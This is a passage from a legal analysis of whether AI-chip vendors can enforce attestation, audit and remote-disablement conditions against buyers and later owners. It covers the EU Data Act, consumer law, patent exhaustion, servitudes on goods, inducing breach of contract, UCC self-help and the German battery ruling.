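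Article 13 applies to contracts concluded after 12 September 2025, according to Hannes Snellman's *Unfair contractual terms related to data access and use between enterprises*. It will extend to some older long-term contracts in September 2027.

### Who may use a chip's data

The Data Act also gives users of "connected products" rights over the data those products generate. It is unclear whether a neocloud's chips qualify. The Act's definition excludes products whose main function is to store, process or transmit data for anyone other than the user. The neocloud is the user here because it owns the chips, but they mostly process data for its tenants, so they appear to be excluded. However, the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions Data Act* (2026) treats servers as excluded "unless they are owned, rented or leased by the user", and the neocloud does own them. The law firm DLA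 Piper (2024) noted that this reading departs from the Act's text. The Commission describes its answers as unofficial, so a court would start with the Act itself. A company that trains its own models on its own chips has a stronger claim under either reading. Article 13 applies whether or not the chips qualify, because it covers any data that businesses share by contract.

Where the product rules apply, the seller must tell the buyer before the sale what data the chip can generate, whether that data is stored on a remote server, and for how long. The buyer can obtain the data free of charge. The vendor may use non-personal data only under a contract with the user, and may not use it to learn things about the user's business that could undermine the user's market position. If the German buyer had resold the 2,000 chips to a French company that had no contract with the vendor, the vendor would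 have had no right to use the data from the chips.

The vendor may pass non-personal data to third parties only to fulfil its contract with the user. It is therefore risky for the vendor to send the chips' reports to the US Bureau of Industry and Security unless the contract provides for it. Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* points out that users may share their data with anyone for any purpose, so it is safer for the buyer to send the reports. Nvidia's signed inventory reports, which customers request for themselves, would suit this arrangement.

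The Data Act also allows companies to protect data with technical measures such as encryption. This gives a vendor no right to disable the chip, and the measures must not stop users from getting their own data.

The EU is revising the law, but these points look likely to survive. Greenberg Traurig found that the draft text from the Council, which represents the member states, does not change the need for a contract with the user or the limits on sharing. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026).

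### Consumers

Consumers don't buy data-centre accelerators, but some of the graphics cards and workstations they buy are powerful enough for export controls to matter. In October 2023, the United States restricted exports to China of Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090, a gaming card. If vendors extended post-sale conditions to such products, they would face much stricter rules for sales to consumers. EU law defines a consumer as a person acting outside their trade or profession, which includes a student who buys a card for gaming but generally not an architect who buys the same card for work.

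Under the EU's 1993 directive on unfair terms, a term that the consumer did not individually negotiate is not binding if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. The directive's examples include terms that allow a seller to change a product's characteristics without a valid reason. Manufacturers often write such terms. *Regulation through “bricking”* (Tusikov, 2019) quotes one in which Fitbit, which makes fitness trackers, reserves the right to disable access to its service "at any time and without notice". A court in the EU would be unlikely to enforce that term against a consumer. Choosing Californian law would not help the company if it markets its products in the consumer's country, because the consumer keeps the protection of their home law. Germany's Federal Court of Justice has already rejected a standard term for remotely blocking a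 leased car battery, in a judgment discussed under remote disablement.

The 2019 directive on the sale of goods covers products that need software to work. The seller must ensure that the consumer receives the updates needed to keep the product working properly, including security updates, for as long as the consumer can reasonably expect. If a graphics card stops working because of a function hidden in its firmware, the buyer can argue that it was defective on delivery. The buyer is usually entitled first to repair or replacement, and then to a price reduction or a refund. The seller is liable for defects that appear within at least two years, or longer if the contract promises to supply software for a longer period.

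The buyer's claim is against the shop, which probably had nothing to do with the decision to disable the card. The shop can then seek compensation from whoever in the supply chain was responsible. A seller can avoid liability for an unusual feature only if it specifically told the consumer about the feature and the consumer expressly and separately accepted it, so a sentence in the licence terms isn't enough.

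A separate 2019 directive covers digital content and services, such as a cloud account that a consumer needs for some of a card's features. A supplier may make changes beyond those needed to keep the service working only if the contract gives a valid reason. If a change does more than minor harm, the supplier must give the consumer advance notice, and the consumer can normally end the contract free of charge within 30 days. Since September 2026, EU rules have also prohibited traders from withholding the fact that a software update will make a product work less well.

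American federal law has no comparable duty to supply updates. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive practices, such as advertising a feature while concealing plans to remove it, and against unfair ones. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A clear warning on the box helps a vendor against either claim, because the buyer knows about the condition and can choose another card. Consumers can't sue under the FTC Act, so they rely on state laws.

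### When manufacturers removed functions

Sony sold its PlayStation 3 console with a feature that let owners install Linux, and some used it for scientific computing. In April 2010, Sony released an update that removed the feature, citing security. Owners who declined the update lost access to online play. Owners brought a class action in California, which a lower court dismissed, but a federal appeals court revived some of the claims in 2014. Sony eventually settled for $3.75 million.

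Tesla owners had a similar complaint in 2019, when an update temporarily lowered the maximum battery voltage of 1,743 Model S cars. Tesla settled in 2021 for $1.5 million, which gave each owner about $625. Neither settlement produced a ruling on whether a manufacturer may remove functions from a product it has sold.

The case closest to complete disablement is Revolv, a hub for controlling lights and other household devices. Tusikov recounts that Nest, a sister company of Google, bought the hub's maker in 2014 and shut down the service in 2016, which left the hubs useless. Nest offered refunds. The FTC warned that "unilaterally rendering the devices inoperable" could be an unfair practice, but did not recommend enforcement action.

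In 2018, Italy's competition authority went further and fined Apple and Samsung after finding that their updates had slowed older phones.

Remote disablement is easier to justify when the vendor has a good reason for it, such as safety. When Samsung's Galaxy Note 7 phones began catching fire in 2016, the company recovered over 90% of the affected phones in a recall and disabled the rest with an update that stopped them from charging. Tusikov, who generally criticises remote disablement, accepts it for dangerous products. A smuggled graphics card poses no such danger to its owner, who may have bought it second-hand without knowing it was smuggled. The vendor would have to rely on national security, and the rules on consumer sales were not written with that in mind.

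### Redrafting the three clauses

Read literally, the disablement clause in the example would let the vendor switch off all 10,000 chips because one missed a report. The attestation and audit clauses need less revision.

| Original clause | Main weakness | Version more likely to survive |
|---|---|---|
| Every chip must produce an attestation once a month | No limit on the data, its use or the duration | For five years, the buyer sends a monthly report of each chip's identity, firmware and approximate location. The vendor uses it only for export compliance. The buyer keeps a copy, has 30 days to fix a fault, and can ask an independent expert to review a failed check. |
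| The vendor may audit on ten days' notice | No limit on frequency or on access to tenants' data | An independent auditor may visit once a year, and again if reports remain missing after 30 days. The auditor checks serial numbers and sales records for these chips, and tells the vendor only about discrepancies. |
| The vendor may disable the chips if the buyer breaches the terms | Applies to any breach and to every chip | The vendor may disable only chips that a court or agreed arbitrator finds the buyer has diverted or deliberately hidden. It gives 30 days' warning, restores the chips if the buyer puts things right, and pays for losses if it disables a chip wrongly. |

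The new disablement clause is far less useful to the vendor, because a smuggler could run the chips for months while the arbitrator considered the evidence. A German court might still reject the clause under the rules on standard terms. The vendor should therefore put each condition in a separate clause that makes sense on its own, so that it can still require reports and audits even if it loses the right to disable the chips.

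## Whether conditions bind later owners

Better drafting helps the vendor only against the German buyer. Because of privity, the vendor cannot sue the Malaysian company that bought 2,000 of the chips under a contract it never joined. Legislatures that have relaxed privity have mostly done so in the outsider's favour. England's Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 lets outsiders enforce promises that others made for their benefit, but two companies still cannot impose a duty on a third. Malaysia, whose contract law comes largely from English law, has kept the older rule that outsiders cannot enforce such promises either.

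The vendor can still claim against the German buyer for the missing reports, but that buyer is insolvent. To enforce its conditions against the Malaysian company, the vendor needs a right that attaches to the chips themselves, and courts have resisted such rights for centuries. The English jurist Edward Coke wrote in 1628 that a seller's restriction on the later use or resale of goods was void because it was "against Trade and Traffique".

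### Patents after a sale

Under the doctrine of exhaustion, an authorised sale of a chip ends the vendor's patent rights over that particular chip, so the vendor cannot use those rights to impose conditions on later owners. Without exhaustion, patents would let vendors avoid the limits of privity, because a patent owner can stop other people from making, using, selling or importing an invention even if they never signed anything. A vendor could then permit use only by owners who send reports and sue everyone else for infringement.

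In the leading case, Lexmark sold toner cartridges at roughly 20% off to customers who agreed to use them once and not to give the empties to anyone but Lexmark. It also fitted each discounted cartridge with a microchip that prevented reuse. Other companies bought the empties, got around the microchip, refilled the cartridges and sold them. These companies had no contract with Lexmark, so it sued them for patent infringement, and a federal appeals court ruled in its favour.

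The US Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Impression Products, Inc. v. Lexmark International, Inc.* (2017). It held that selling a product exhausts all of the seller's patent rights in it, whatever restrictions the seller announces. The Court noted that a shop that repairs and resells used cars would struggle if every maker of a car part could restrict resale. It also relied on *Quanta v. LG Electronics* (2008), in which a company had sold microprocessors on condition that buyers combine them only with its own parts. One buyer ignored the condition, and the patent owner could not sue it for infringement.

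Lexmark had sold some of its cartridges abroad, and the Court held that those sales exhausted its US patent rights in them too. The US government had proposed, as a compromise, letting a seller keep its patent rights in a foreign sale by expressly reserving them. The Court rejected this, reasoning that rights that stay attached to an item as it is resold burden people who had no part in the original deal. Justice Ginsburg dissented on foreign sales.

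The decision did not change contract law. Lexmark's restrictions might have been enforceable against the customers who accepted them, but the patent scholar Rantanen noted that contract law has its own limits, including privity, the rule that a contract generally binds only its parties. The Court also did not consider whether Lexmark was allowed to use the microchip.

Other countries also treat a domestic sale as exhausting the patent. Their rules on foreign sales differ, and in some countries a notice or an express reservation still matters.

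| Place | Sales that exhaust the patent | Effect of an express restriction |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Any authorised sale, at home or abroad | None |
| EU | A sale by the patent owner, or with its consent, in the European Economic Area (EEA) | Generally none after a sale there. A sale elsewhere usually leaves the patent intact. |
| United Kingdom | An authorised sale in the UK or the EEA | After a sale elsewhere, it can bind later buyers who had notice |
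| Japan | A sale in Japan, and a sale abroad unless the seller excluded Japan | After a sale abroad, it binds later buyers only if the product is clearly marked |
| China | A sale by the patent owner or its licensee, at home or abroad | The Patent Law makes no exception for it |

The Japanese rule comes from a 1997 Supreme Court decision. BBS, a German manufacturer, had sold car wheels in Germany, and other companies had imported them into Japan. BBS lost because it had not excluded Japan from the sale or marked the wheels. The EU's unitary patent has an exception where the patent owner has "legitimate grounds" to oppose further sales. A vendor might argue that smuggling is such a ground, but in trade mark law the same idea mostly applies to altered or damaged goods.

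None of this helps the vendor against the Malaysian company. The vendor authorised the sale to Germany, and Malaysia's Patents Act allows people to import and use products made with the patent owner's consent, even if that consent was conditional. The firmware and drivers raise a separate copyright question, discussed under licensed capacity.

### Restrictions that travel with goods

Under land law, a landowner can sell a field on condition that nobody hunts there, and this condition, called a servitude, can bind every later owner. If courts recognised servitudes on movable goods, the vendor's terms would have bound the Malaysian company when it acquired the chips.

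American courts have usually refused to bind later owners to a seller's conditions. In *John D. Park & Sons v. Hartman* (1907), a medicine manufacturer sold to wholesalers on terms that controlled resale prices. A discount reseller knew of the terms but had not agreed to them. The federal appeals court held that the manufacturer could not bind later buyers to its contract merely by giving them notice.

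English law once seemed more promising. *De Mattos v Gibson* (1859), which concerned a mortgaged ship hired to carry coal to Suez, gave rise to the broad principle that someone who acquires an interest in property, knowing of an earlier contract about it, may not use the property in breach of that contract. The Privy Council applied similar reasoning in *Lord Strathcona Steamship Co., Ltd. v. Dominion Coal Co., Ltd.* (1925) to a buyer who knew when it bought a ship that the ship was on a long charter. It treated the buyer as a constructive trustee, someone who must hold property partly for another's benefit.

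Later judges narrowed the principle or doubted it. In *Port Line v Ben Line* (1958), the High Court declined to apply it for a ship's charterer who wanted money rather than an injunction. Conditions on ordinary goods had already been rejected in *Taddy v Sterious* (1904), where a tobacco manufacturer printed a minimum price on its terms of sale. The court held that such conditions do not bind later buyers, even a retailer who knew about them.

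Attestation faces a further difficulty because sending a monthly report is a positive act, as is opening a data centre to an auditor. Even with land, English courts will stop a later owner from doing something forbidden but generally won't make that owner perform an earlier owner's positive promises. According to a judgment reproduced in legalguide.ie's *Contracts & Title*, compelling performance would contradict privity. In *Law Debenture v Ural Caspian* (1993), the High Court applied the same limit to the principle in *De Mattos*. Accepting remote disablement is closer to a negative duty, because the owner only has to refrain from blocking it. The *De Mattos* principle therefore fits remote disablement best, although it is the harshest of the three conditions, but the Malaysian company would still need to have known about the condition.

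German law reaches a similar result by statute. Under section 137 of the Civil Code, a contract cannot remove an owner's power to transfer its property. A promise not to resell is valid between the parties, but if the German buyer breaks it, the Malaysian company still becomes the owner. German law also has a closed list of property rights, which does not include a duty to send reports.

### The Californian exception

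California, where the vendor is based, is more willing to recognise servitudes on goods. In *Nadell v. Grasso* (1959), a company bought damaged containers of Kraft fruit salad and promised to repackage the contents before sale. To protect the brand, the court enforced that promise against a later buyer who knew of it and ignored it.

Courts rarely followed *Nadell* until *Maira E. Duarte Juarez v. David S. Ward* (2023), a dispute over an Academy Award. David Ward won an Oscar for writing *The Sting* and signed an agreement to offer the statuette to the Academy for $10 before selling it. Maira Juarez later obtained a judgment against him for unpaid wages and wanted the statuette sold. The California Court of Appeal held that the restriction bound Juarez because she had notice of it and it was reasonable, so she was entitled to the $10.

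A chip vendor could argue that diversion to a foreign military damages its reputation at least as much as the auction of an Oscar damages the Academy's. But the court called the Oscar an "unusual case", partly because the statuettes are not articles of trade. Chips are articles of trade, and the vendor sold 10,000 of them at once. Californian property law would also be hard to apply, since courts normally decide rights in goods under the law of the place where the goods were when they were transferred, and these chips were in Germany and then in Malaysia.

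*Contract-Wrapped Property* (D'Onfro, Harvard Law Review, 2024) argues that other American courts are creating similar restrictions without realising it. Its main example is roof shingles made by Tamko, which printed its terms on the packaging. Roofers opened and discarded the packaging. When homeowners sued over defective shingles, several courts held that the roofers had accepted Tamko's terms as the homeowners' agents, but Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected that reasoning. Under the agency reasoning, a vendor's terms would not bind the Malaysian company, because the German buyer bought the chips for itself and resold them. They could bind an end user that hired a broker to buy chips on its behalf.

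### Whether dangerous goods should be different

The usual objection to servitudes on goods is the effort buyers would need to find out about them. Scott (2018), in *Post-Sale Contractual Restrictions*, repeats an example from the legal scholars Thomas Merrill and Henry Smith. If one person could sell a watch without the right to use it on Mondays, everyone who buys a watch would have to check for such restrictions. Scott adds that land, unlike most goods, is unique, expensive, recorded in public registers and slow to change hands, so buyers can reasonably investigate it.

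AI chips are more like land in some of these respects. Each costs $30,000 in the example and has a serial number and an identity that can be verified cryptographically. A vendor could set up a free online register, and checking 2,000 serial numbers would cost almost nothing compared with a $60 million purchase. The harm from a diverted chip also falls mainly on people outside the sale, and damages from the first buyer cannot undo it. A court could therefore make an exception for goods that threaten public safety. The exception would bind only buyers who had clear notice and would cover only conditions that address the danger.

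This answers much of the objection about notice, but a buyer could still take on burdens that are hard to see. A server contains components from many suppliers, and each could claim that its parts were security-sensitive. The buyer would have to read all their terms and keep monitoring them, since some might let the supplier make changes later. A lender would have to do the same before accepting the servers as collateral, and might lend less. D'Onfro also warns that restrictions on goods suppress repair, reuse and competition. For example, a vendor could sell more new chips by vetoing the resale of old ones.

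If courts must recognise such restrictions, D'Onfro would at least make them unenforceable against buyers who had no notice of them. She would not count packaging as notice, because people discard it before they resell the goods. She would also let certain resellers sell goods free of restrictions so that people can reuse them. That would help honest buyers of second-hand servers, but smugglers would try to use the same exemption.

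D'Onfro argues that legislatures, not courts, should decide whether to create new kinds of property, and that seems right for chips. A legislature can set up an official register, limit the conditions and provide an appeal, whereas a court would have to enforce whatever the vendor wrote. Governments can also impose duties directly on every holder, as export controls already do. The risk of diversion is a good reason for a public rule, but a weaker reason to give a private seller permanent rights over its customers' property.

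### Getting the next buyer to agree

The simplest substitute for a servitude is a pass-on clause. The German buyer would promise not to transfer any chip until the new owner has signed the same terms, including the pass-on clause itself. If everyone complies, the vendor has a direct contract with each owner. The terms in the example contain no such clause, so the German buyer broke its promise to supply reports but no promise about how to resell.

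Petrol companies and landlords have long used clauses of this kind. *It takes two to tango*, a paper by the English barristers' chambers Maitland Chambers, describes a garage owner that had agreed to buy its petrol from Esso and to obtain a similar promise from any successor. Another company bought the garage owner and had it transfer the site to a sister company without obtaining that promise. In 1973 the High Court ordered the sister company to transfer the site back.

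That remedy was available because the new owner had set out to defeat the clause. If the buyer were innocent, the vendor could only claim damages from the seller who failed to obtain the signature, and in the example that seller is insolvent.

The vendor could instead require its consent before any resale, so that it can investigate the buyer, insist on a signature and perhaps discover a suspicious sale before the chips leave. A court can block a sale that breaches the clause if the vendor learns of it in time, but after the sale, section 137 of the German Civil Code protects the new owner's title. The clause needs a clear compliance purpose, because EU competition law restricts attempts to stop goods from moving between member states.

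### Buying the chips back or keeping ownership

Under a buy-back clause, an owner that wants to sell must first offer the chips to the vendor. The vendor can then keep them from a buyer it distrusts without having to prove anything. Buying back these 2,000 chips at half the original price would cost $30 million. A price of $10, like the Academy's, would deter resale altogether, but a court would be much less likely to uphold it for equipment that a company bought at full price.

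The Academy also had an advantage that a chip vendor would lack, because Ward still had his Oscar and handed it over. A smuggler will not offer the chips to the vendor first, and once they are in Malaysia, the vendor's right to buy them back is another promise the German company has not kept.

A vendor might try to keep title to the chips until the buyer has fulfilled every condition. Sellers commonly keep title until the customer pays, but the German buyer has paid in full. Under the UCC, a seller that keeps title after delivery has only a security interest, whatever the contract calls it. German law lets sellers keep title more freely, but using it to enforce years of reporting after full payment would be hard to reconcile with a sale. A vendor that wants to remain the owner should lease the chips instead of selling them.

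Good-faith buyers are another obstacle. Under German law, someone who buys goods in good faith from a seller who possesses but does not own them generally becomes the owner, unless the goods were lost or stolen. The UCC also protects many good-faith buyers. Scott describes a case in which Johnson & Johnson sold goods to a trading company that had promised to distribute them only in Poland. Intermediaries diverted the goods to the United States, where Johnson & Johnson tried to stop Quality King from selling them. The court refused because there was too little evidence that Quality King knew of a problem, and Quality King had no duty to investigate. The Malaysian company could make the same argument.

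### Suing a buyer who knew

Tort law, which covers wrongs that do not depend on a contract, offers the vendor its best claim against a later owner. In England, it is unlawful to induce someone to break a contract. *Tort of Inducing a Breach of Contract* (Hill, 2025) sets out the requirements from a 2024 Court of Appeal decision. The defendant must persuade, encourage or assist the party that breaks the contract, know about the contract and the effect of its conduct, intend the breach, and have no legal justification.

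The case closest to chip smuggling is *British Motor Trade Association v Salvadori* (1949). New cars were scarce in Britain after the war, and buyers had to promise not to resell them for a year. Traders got cars from these buyers and resold them for far more than the list price. The High Court held the traders liable even though they had not made the promise themselves. It reasoned that a trader who knows of the promise and offers a high enough price persuades the owner to break it.

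Lawyers have since disagreed about whether buying from a willing seller is enough to make the buyer liable for the seller's breach of contract. *Lictor Anstalt v Mir Steel UK Ltd* (2014) suggests that it can be. A Liechtenstein company claimed to own a steel mill that it had supplied to a plant in Wales. The plant's insolvency administrators sold the site and the mill to a buyer who knew of the claim and had accepted the risk. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, the parties to the transfer had committed the tort of procuring a breach of contract. The supplier had lost ownership of the mill because it had become part of the land, but the supplier could still sue the buyer for its part in the breach.

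The Malaysian company's liability therefore depends on what it knew before it bought the chips. Deliberately ignoring obvious signs can count as knowledge. But Maitland Chambers notes that an honest, even muddled, belief that there was no breach is a defence, and legal advice can support it. A letter to known resellers before they buy would be better evidence than a warning on the server's startup screen, which would come too late to prove what the buyer knew at the time of purchase.

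American law has a similar tort, though D'Onfro points out that it usually leads to damages rather than an order controlling the goods. German law is less favourable to the vendor because it holds a buyer liable only for seriously improper conduct, such as helping to plan the breach. Knowingly buying from someone who is breaking a contract is not enough.

### Refusing to support untracked chips

Privity also protects the vendor, which owes the Malaysian company no repairs, technical help or new software unless it has promised them to later owners or a statute requires them. The vendor can therefore make support conditional on registration and monthly reports, within the limits of competition law described earlier. It needs no servitude or lawsuit to do this, and the arrangement gives honest second-hand buyers a reason to identify themselves.

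It has less effect on a smuggler, who can keep using the chips without new software and may find someone else to repair them.

### Where the chain breaks

Suppose the vendor had included a pass-on clause and the Malaysian company had signed the terms. The company then sold the chips to a trader who knew about the clause but refused to sign, and the trader sold them to a data centre. Under English law, the vendor's position against each owner would probably be as follows.

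| Owner | Promise to the vendor | Vendor's claim |
|---|---|---|
| German buyer | Yes | None for the resale, because it obtained the next owner's signature |
| Malaysian company | Yes | Damages for breaking the pass-on clause |
| Trader | None, but it knew of the clause | Inducing a breach, and perhaps an order to return the chips while it still has them |
| Data centre | None | Probably none |

The last row follows from the appeal in *Law Debenture v Ural Caspian* (1995). A company had promised not to transfer certain shares unless the new owner took on its obligations. It transferred them anyway, and the new owner soon passed them on. The Court of Appeal rejected the claim against the second recipient because the breach had happened before that recipient became involved. A smuggler can therefore put a shell company between the seller who breaks the promise and the data centre that uses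 the chips. The vendor would have to prove that the data centre was part of the plan from the start, and the vendor may not know which data centre has the chips.

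## Remote disablement as a private remedy

A vendor that can't sue whoever has its chips may still be able to switch them off. But most legal systems discourage self-help, which means enforcing a right without first going to court. They make exceptions mainly for people who have a property right in the thing they want to seize or disable.

Three kinds of company might want to disable a customer's chips. An unpaid seller with a security interest in the chips has a debt to collect. A lessor still owns the chips and has a right to get them back when the lease ends. A vendor that has received the full price has no debt to collect and no right to the chips. It wants the customer to follow a rule, such as sending monthly reports, and would enforce that rule by disabling chips the customer owns.

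In *Automating Repossession* (2022), a detailed study of the American rules reprinted in the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Remote Control* (2024), the law professor Moringiello argues that remote disablement is a remedy for secured creditors, because they bargained for an interest in the debtor's property. A creditor without such an interest would commit trespass to chattels, the tort of interfering with goods in someone else's possession, by disabling them. A vendor that has been paid in full therefore has the weakest claim to this remedy.

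An American vendor might take a security interest in chips that the buyer has already paid for. The UCC allows a security interest to secure the performance of a promise as well as the payment of a debt, so the contract could treat a missing report as a default. But a secured creditor that sells the equipment may keep only what the debtor owes it, plus its costs. If the contract sets a charge of $1,000 for a missing report, the vendor could keep only $1,000 plus its costs from the sale of a $30,000 chip. A lender to the buyer would also want its own claim on the chips to rank ahead of the vendor's.

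### What section 9-609 allows

Under section 9-609 of the UCC, a secured creditor whose debtor has defaulted may take the collateral (the property that secures the debt) or leave it in place and "render equipment unusable". The creditor can do either without a court order if there is no "breach of the peace". Lessors have a similar right against customers who default. According to the official comments in D.C. Council (2000), disabling is an alternative for heavy equipment that would be impractical or too expensive to remove and store, but the section does not excuse unreasonable conduct.

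The right to disable covers only equipment, a category that excludes consumer goods and inventory. Chips that a cloud company uses to provide its service are probably equipment, but chips it holds for resale are inventory. A creditor could repossess the chips held for resale but could not rely on this rule to disable them.

The drafters wrote the rule in the 1950s, when a creditor had to send someone into a factory to disable a machine. Lawyers disagree about whether the rule also covers a command sent over a network. According to Moringiello, Thomas Hudson and Daniel Laudicina argued in 2006, in the context of car loans, that if remote disablement counts as repossession, it is peaceful. If it is a separate remedy, they argued, it fits the policy of a code that already lets creditors disable equipment.

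However, courts have found breaches of the peace without any violence. In 1988 the Kansas Supreme Court held that a creditor had breached the peace by breaking a lock at a debtor's business, even though it replaced the lock afterwards. Many courts also require a creditor to stop if the debtor objects at the time. A remote command can disable hardware behind a locked door, and the debtor may learn of it too late to object. The UCC does not let the parties define in their contract what counts as a breach of the peace.

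Gitter (1993), in *Self-Help Remedies for Software Vendors*, compared entering a computer system without a valid access code to breaking through a locked door. But he thought this comparison would be hard to sustain, because the rule against breaking in exists to prevent violence, and a vendor who enters a system remotely doesn't meet the customer face to face.

Moringiello concludes that the UCC's wording is broad enough to allow remote disablement of business equipment, though not of consumer goods. She wants the code to permit it expressly and to replace the breach-of-the-peace test with limits that fit the harm. A remote shutdown is unlikely to start a fight, but it can close a business or endanger people who have nothing to do with the debt. She points to satellite finance, where a treaty protocol lets creditors take control of a satellite but restricts them if it provides a public service.

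### Connecticut's conditions

Connecticut added limits of this kind to its version of section 9-609 in 2001. According to the text on FindLaw, a secured creditor may use "electronic self-help" only under these conditions:

- The contract must specifically authorise it. A consumer must agree to it separately.
- The creditor must give at least 15 days' notice, describe the breach and name someone the debtor can contact.
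- The creditor must not use it if it has reason to know that this will cause substantial harm to public health or safety, or grave harm to the public interest that substantially affects outsiders.

A debtor can claim damages for wrongful use, including consequential losses such as lost business, even if the contract excludes them.

The definition of electronic self-help includes using electronic means to locate the collateral. After a default, a secured creditor would therefore apparently have to give 15 days' notice before pinging chips to find out where they are. That would give a dishonest debtor time to disconnect them.

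The rule on public harm is hard to apply to a cloud company, whose tenants might include a hospital. The creditor may not know who the tenants are, especially if the contract keeps their names confidential. The notice period gives the cloud company a chance to warn the creditor, and gives tenants time to move their work elsewhere.

In Colorado, a creditor may not disable a program embedded in equipment if immediate injury to people or property is reasonably foreseeable. Several other states regulate remote disablement only in consumer car loans. Nevada's limits, for example, do not apply to vehicles for business use, according to FindLaw's *Use or installment by creditor or long-term lessor*.

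A vendor that has been paid in full could not rely on Connecticut's statute even if it gave 15 days' notice, because the statute only regulates a right that secured creditors already have.

### When software suppliers shut customers down

Software suppliers were disabling their customers' systems long before AI chips existed. In 1990 Logisticon was developing a warehouse system for the cosmetics company Revlon. Gitter recounts that Revlon was dissatisfied with the first phase, withheld part of the payment and cancelled the rest of the contract. Logisticon used the dial-up access it had for development and testing to disable the software, and promised to restore it once Revlon paid. Revlon's two main distribution centres closed for three days, which delayed $20 million of deliveries. Revlon sued, but the companies settled on undisclosed terms, so no court decided whether the shutdown was lawful.

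In a Minnesota case a year later, two agricultural dealers had defaulted on payments for leased computer hardware and software. A federal court held that the contract authorised the supplier to deactivate the software. But in *Clayton X-Ray v. Professional Systems* (1991), a Missouri appeal court upheld a verdict against a supplier that had locked a customer's computer system over an unpaid bill.

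Software companies then sought a general right to disable programs after a breach. Cohen (1998) objected in *Copyright and the Jurisprudence of Self-Help* that a proposed addition to the UCC would authorise unprecedented intrusion into homes and offices. The drafters later added safeguards, including 15 days' notice, but the final version of the model law banned electronic self-help. Only Maryland and Virginia enacted the model law. The American Law Institute's 2010 principles for software contracts allow a supplier to disable software only with a court order, and never in consumer or mass-market deals.

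All three lawsuits began with a dispute over payment. There is less authority on suppliers that have been paid and want to enforce a rule of conduct. Fulmer (2026), a lawyer for software customers, says in *Fighting The Software Kill Switch Under California Law* that California has few published decisions on vendor shutdowns. She expects courts to take a clear suspension clause seriously. A customer has a better case if the supplier goes beyond the clause, skips the required notice or uses the threat of a shutdown to collect a claim it knows is inflated.

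Much of Fulmer's advice concerns software that a supplier hosts on its own servers, whereas a command that disables a chip in the customer's building interferes with the customer's property. The customer could therefore also sue for trespass to chattels. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), Intel lost such a claim over unwanted emails because they had not damaged its computers or impaired their functioning. The owner of a disabled chip could easily prove impairment. The vendor's main defence would be that the buyer consented in the contract, which might succeed against that buyer but not against a later owner who had not agreed to the terms.

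### The German battery case

Germany's Federal Court of Justice has ruled against a company that had a better claim than a chip vendor would, because it had leased out its hardware rather than sold it. Renault's bank leased batteries to drivers who had bought their electric cars separately. Its standard terms allowed it to block a battery from recharging, after 14 days' notice, if it ended the lease early for good cause. According to Basic Tutorials' *BGH*, the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale Sachsen sued over the clause. The Düsseldorf appeal court ruled against the bank in October 2021, in what the German law firm Ferner Alsdorf thinks was the first appeal decision of its kind. The Federal Court of Justice largely upheld that ruling in October 2022 (case XII ZR 89/21).

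The courts relied partly on possession, which German law protects separately from ownership. A customer whose lease has ended must return the battery, but if the customer refuses, the owner has to get a court order. Halkenhäuser and Kainer (2023) explain in *Selbstjustiz bei Mietbatterien?* that the driver still had the battery after the block, but it no longer worked as a battery. They compare blocking the battery to changing the locks on a rented flat. The driver's agreement to the clause was not enough, because people can withdraw consent to such interference at any time before it happens.

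The clause also let Renault's bank block the battery first and leave the driver to sue, whereas a lessor that wants its property back normally has to sue and show that it validly ended the lease. Noerr's *German Federal Court of Justice* notes that a driver who withheld rent, perhaps because of a defect, would always risk termination and a shutdown. The court held that the lessor should bear the risk of unauthorised use after a lease ends, since it can claim compensation or ask for a deposit at the start.

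It also mattered that the driver owned the car. Other manufacturers' batteries did not fit, so the bank could immobilise the car, which was worth much more than the battery. Disabling AI chips would similarly leave the buyer's servers, network equipment and cooling systems idle. The comparison is imperfect because the chips often cost more than the equipment around them, but the vendor in the example owns neither the chips nor that equipment.

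German scholars disagree about the battery ruling's reasoning on possession. In 2009 the Federal Court of Justice held that a landlord who cuts off a former tenant's utilities does not interfere with possession. Critics argue that a remote block is similar, or that the driver only ever received a battery with a built-in limit. Halkenhäuser and Kainer reply that utilities come from outside, whereas the ability to recharge is part of the battery. On that view, a chip vendor could stop providing support but could not send a command that stops the chip. A chip that needs regular permission to keep running is harder to classify (discussed under expiring certificates).

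According to Noerr, the court found the clause invalid "at least in relation to consumers", so the ruling does not settle whether such a clause is valid in a business contract. A cloud company can judge the risks better than a driver can, and might have negotiated the clause. But possession law protects businesses too, and the company could still withdraw its consent even if it had negotiated the clause. The vendor would therefore probably need a court order requiring the company to tolerate the shutdown, even with the narrower disablement clause set out earlier.

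German law allows self-help if the authorities can't act in time and the delay would endanger the claim. A vendor that discovers on a Sunday that its chips are about to leave the country might qualify. A vendor that has already waited 30 days for a missing report would find it hard to justify not going to court.

Manufacturers have more freedom when their products are dangerous. In March 2022, after three home storage batteries had exploded, their manufacturer remotely put all of its roughly 66,000 units in Germany on standby. It began restoring them in mid-April, but limited their capacity after fires the following year. One owner, who had bought his battery from a dealer, sued the manufacturer. LG Traunstein, a Bavarian regional court, rejected his claim in *Beseitigung behaupteter Mängel an einem Akkumulator* (2025). It held that the manufacturer could temporarily restrict the batteries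 while it investigated, because manufacturers must protect people from dangers that their products create. Disabling a chip over a missed report is different, because the missed report creates no fire risk and the vendor would want to keep the chip off until the owner complied.

### English law on interference with goods

English law is less clear about goods that stay with their owner but stop working. Conversion, the main tort for misappropriating goods, generally requires the owner to lose possession. In *Club Cruise v Department for Transport* (2008), the High Court held that officials who had wrongly detained a cruise ship in port had not converted it, because its owner still possessed it. Trespass to goods requires direct physical interference. A remote command alters the state of a chip's circuits, which may be enough, but English courts have not settled the point.

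A buyer has a simpler claim against the seller, based on the seller's implied promise not to disturb the buyer's possession of the goods. In *Rubicon Computer Systems v United Paints* (2000), a supplier installed a time lock on a computer system it had sold, during a payment dispute with the customer. The Court of Appeal held that locking the customer out breached this promise. If English law governed the chip sale, the vendor could exclude the promise because the sale is international, but only with clear wording.

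A lessor is in a better position in England than in Germany. Once a business lease has ended, the lessor can generally retake its goods without a court order if it does so peacefully, and an English court may well accept a clause that lets the lessor disable them instead.

### Harm to the cloud company's tenants

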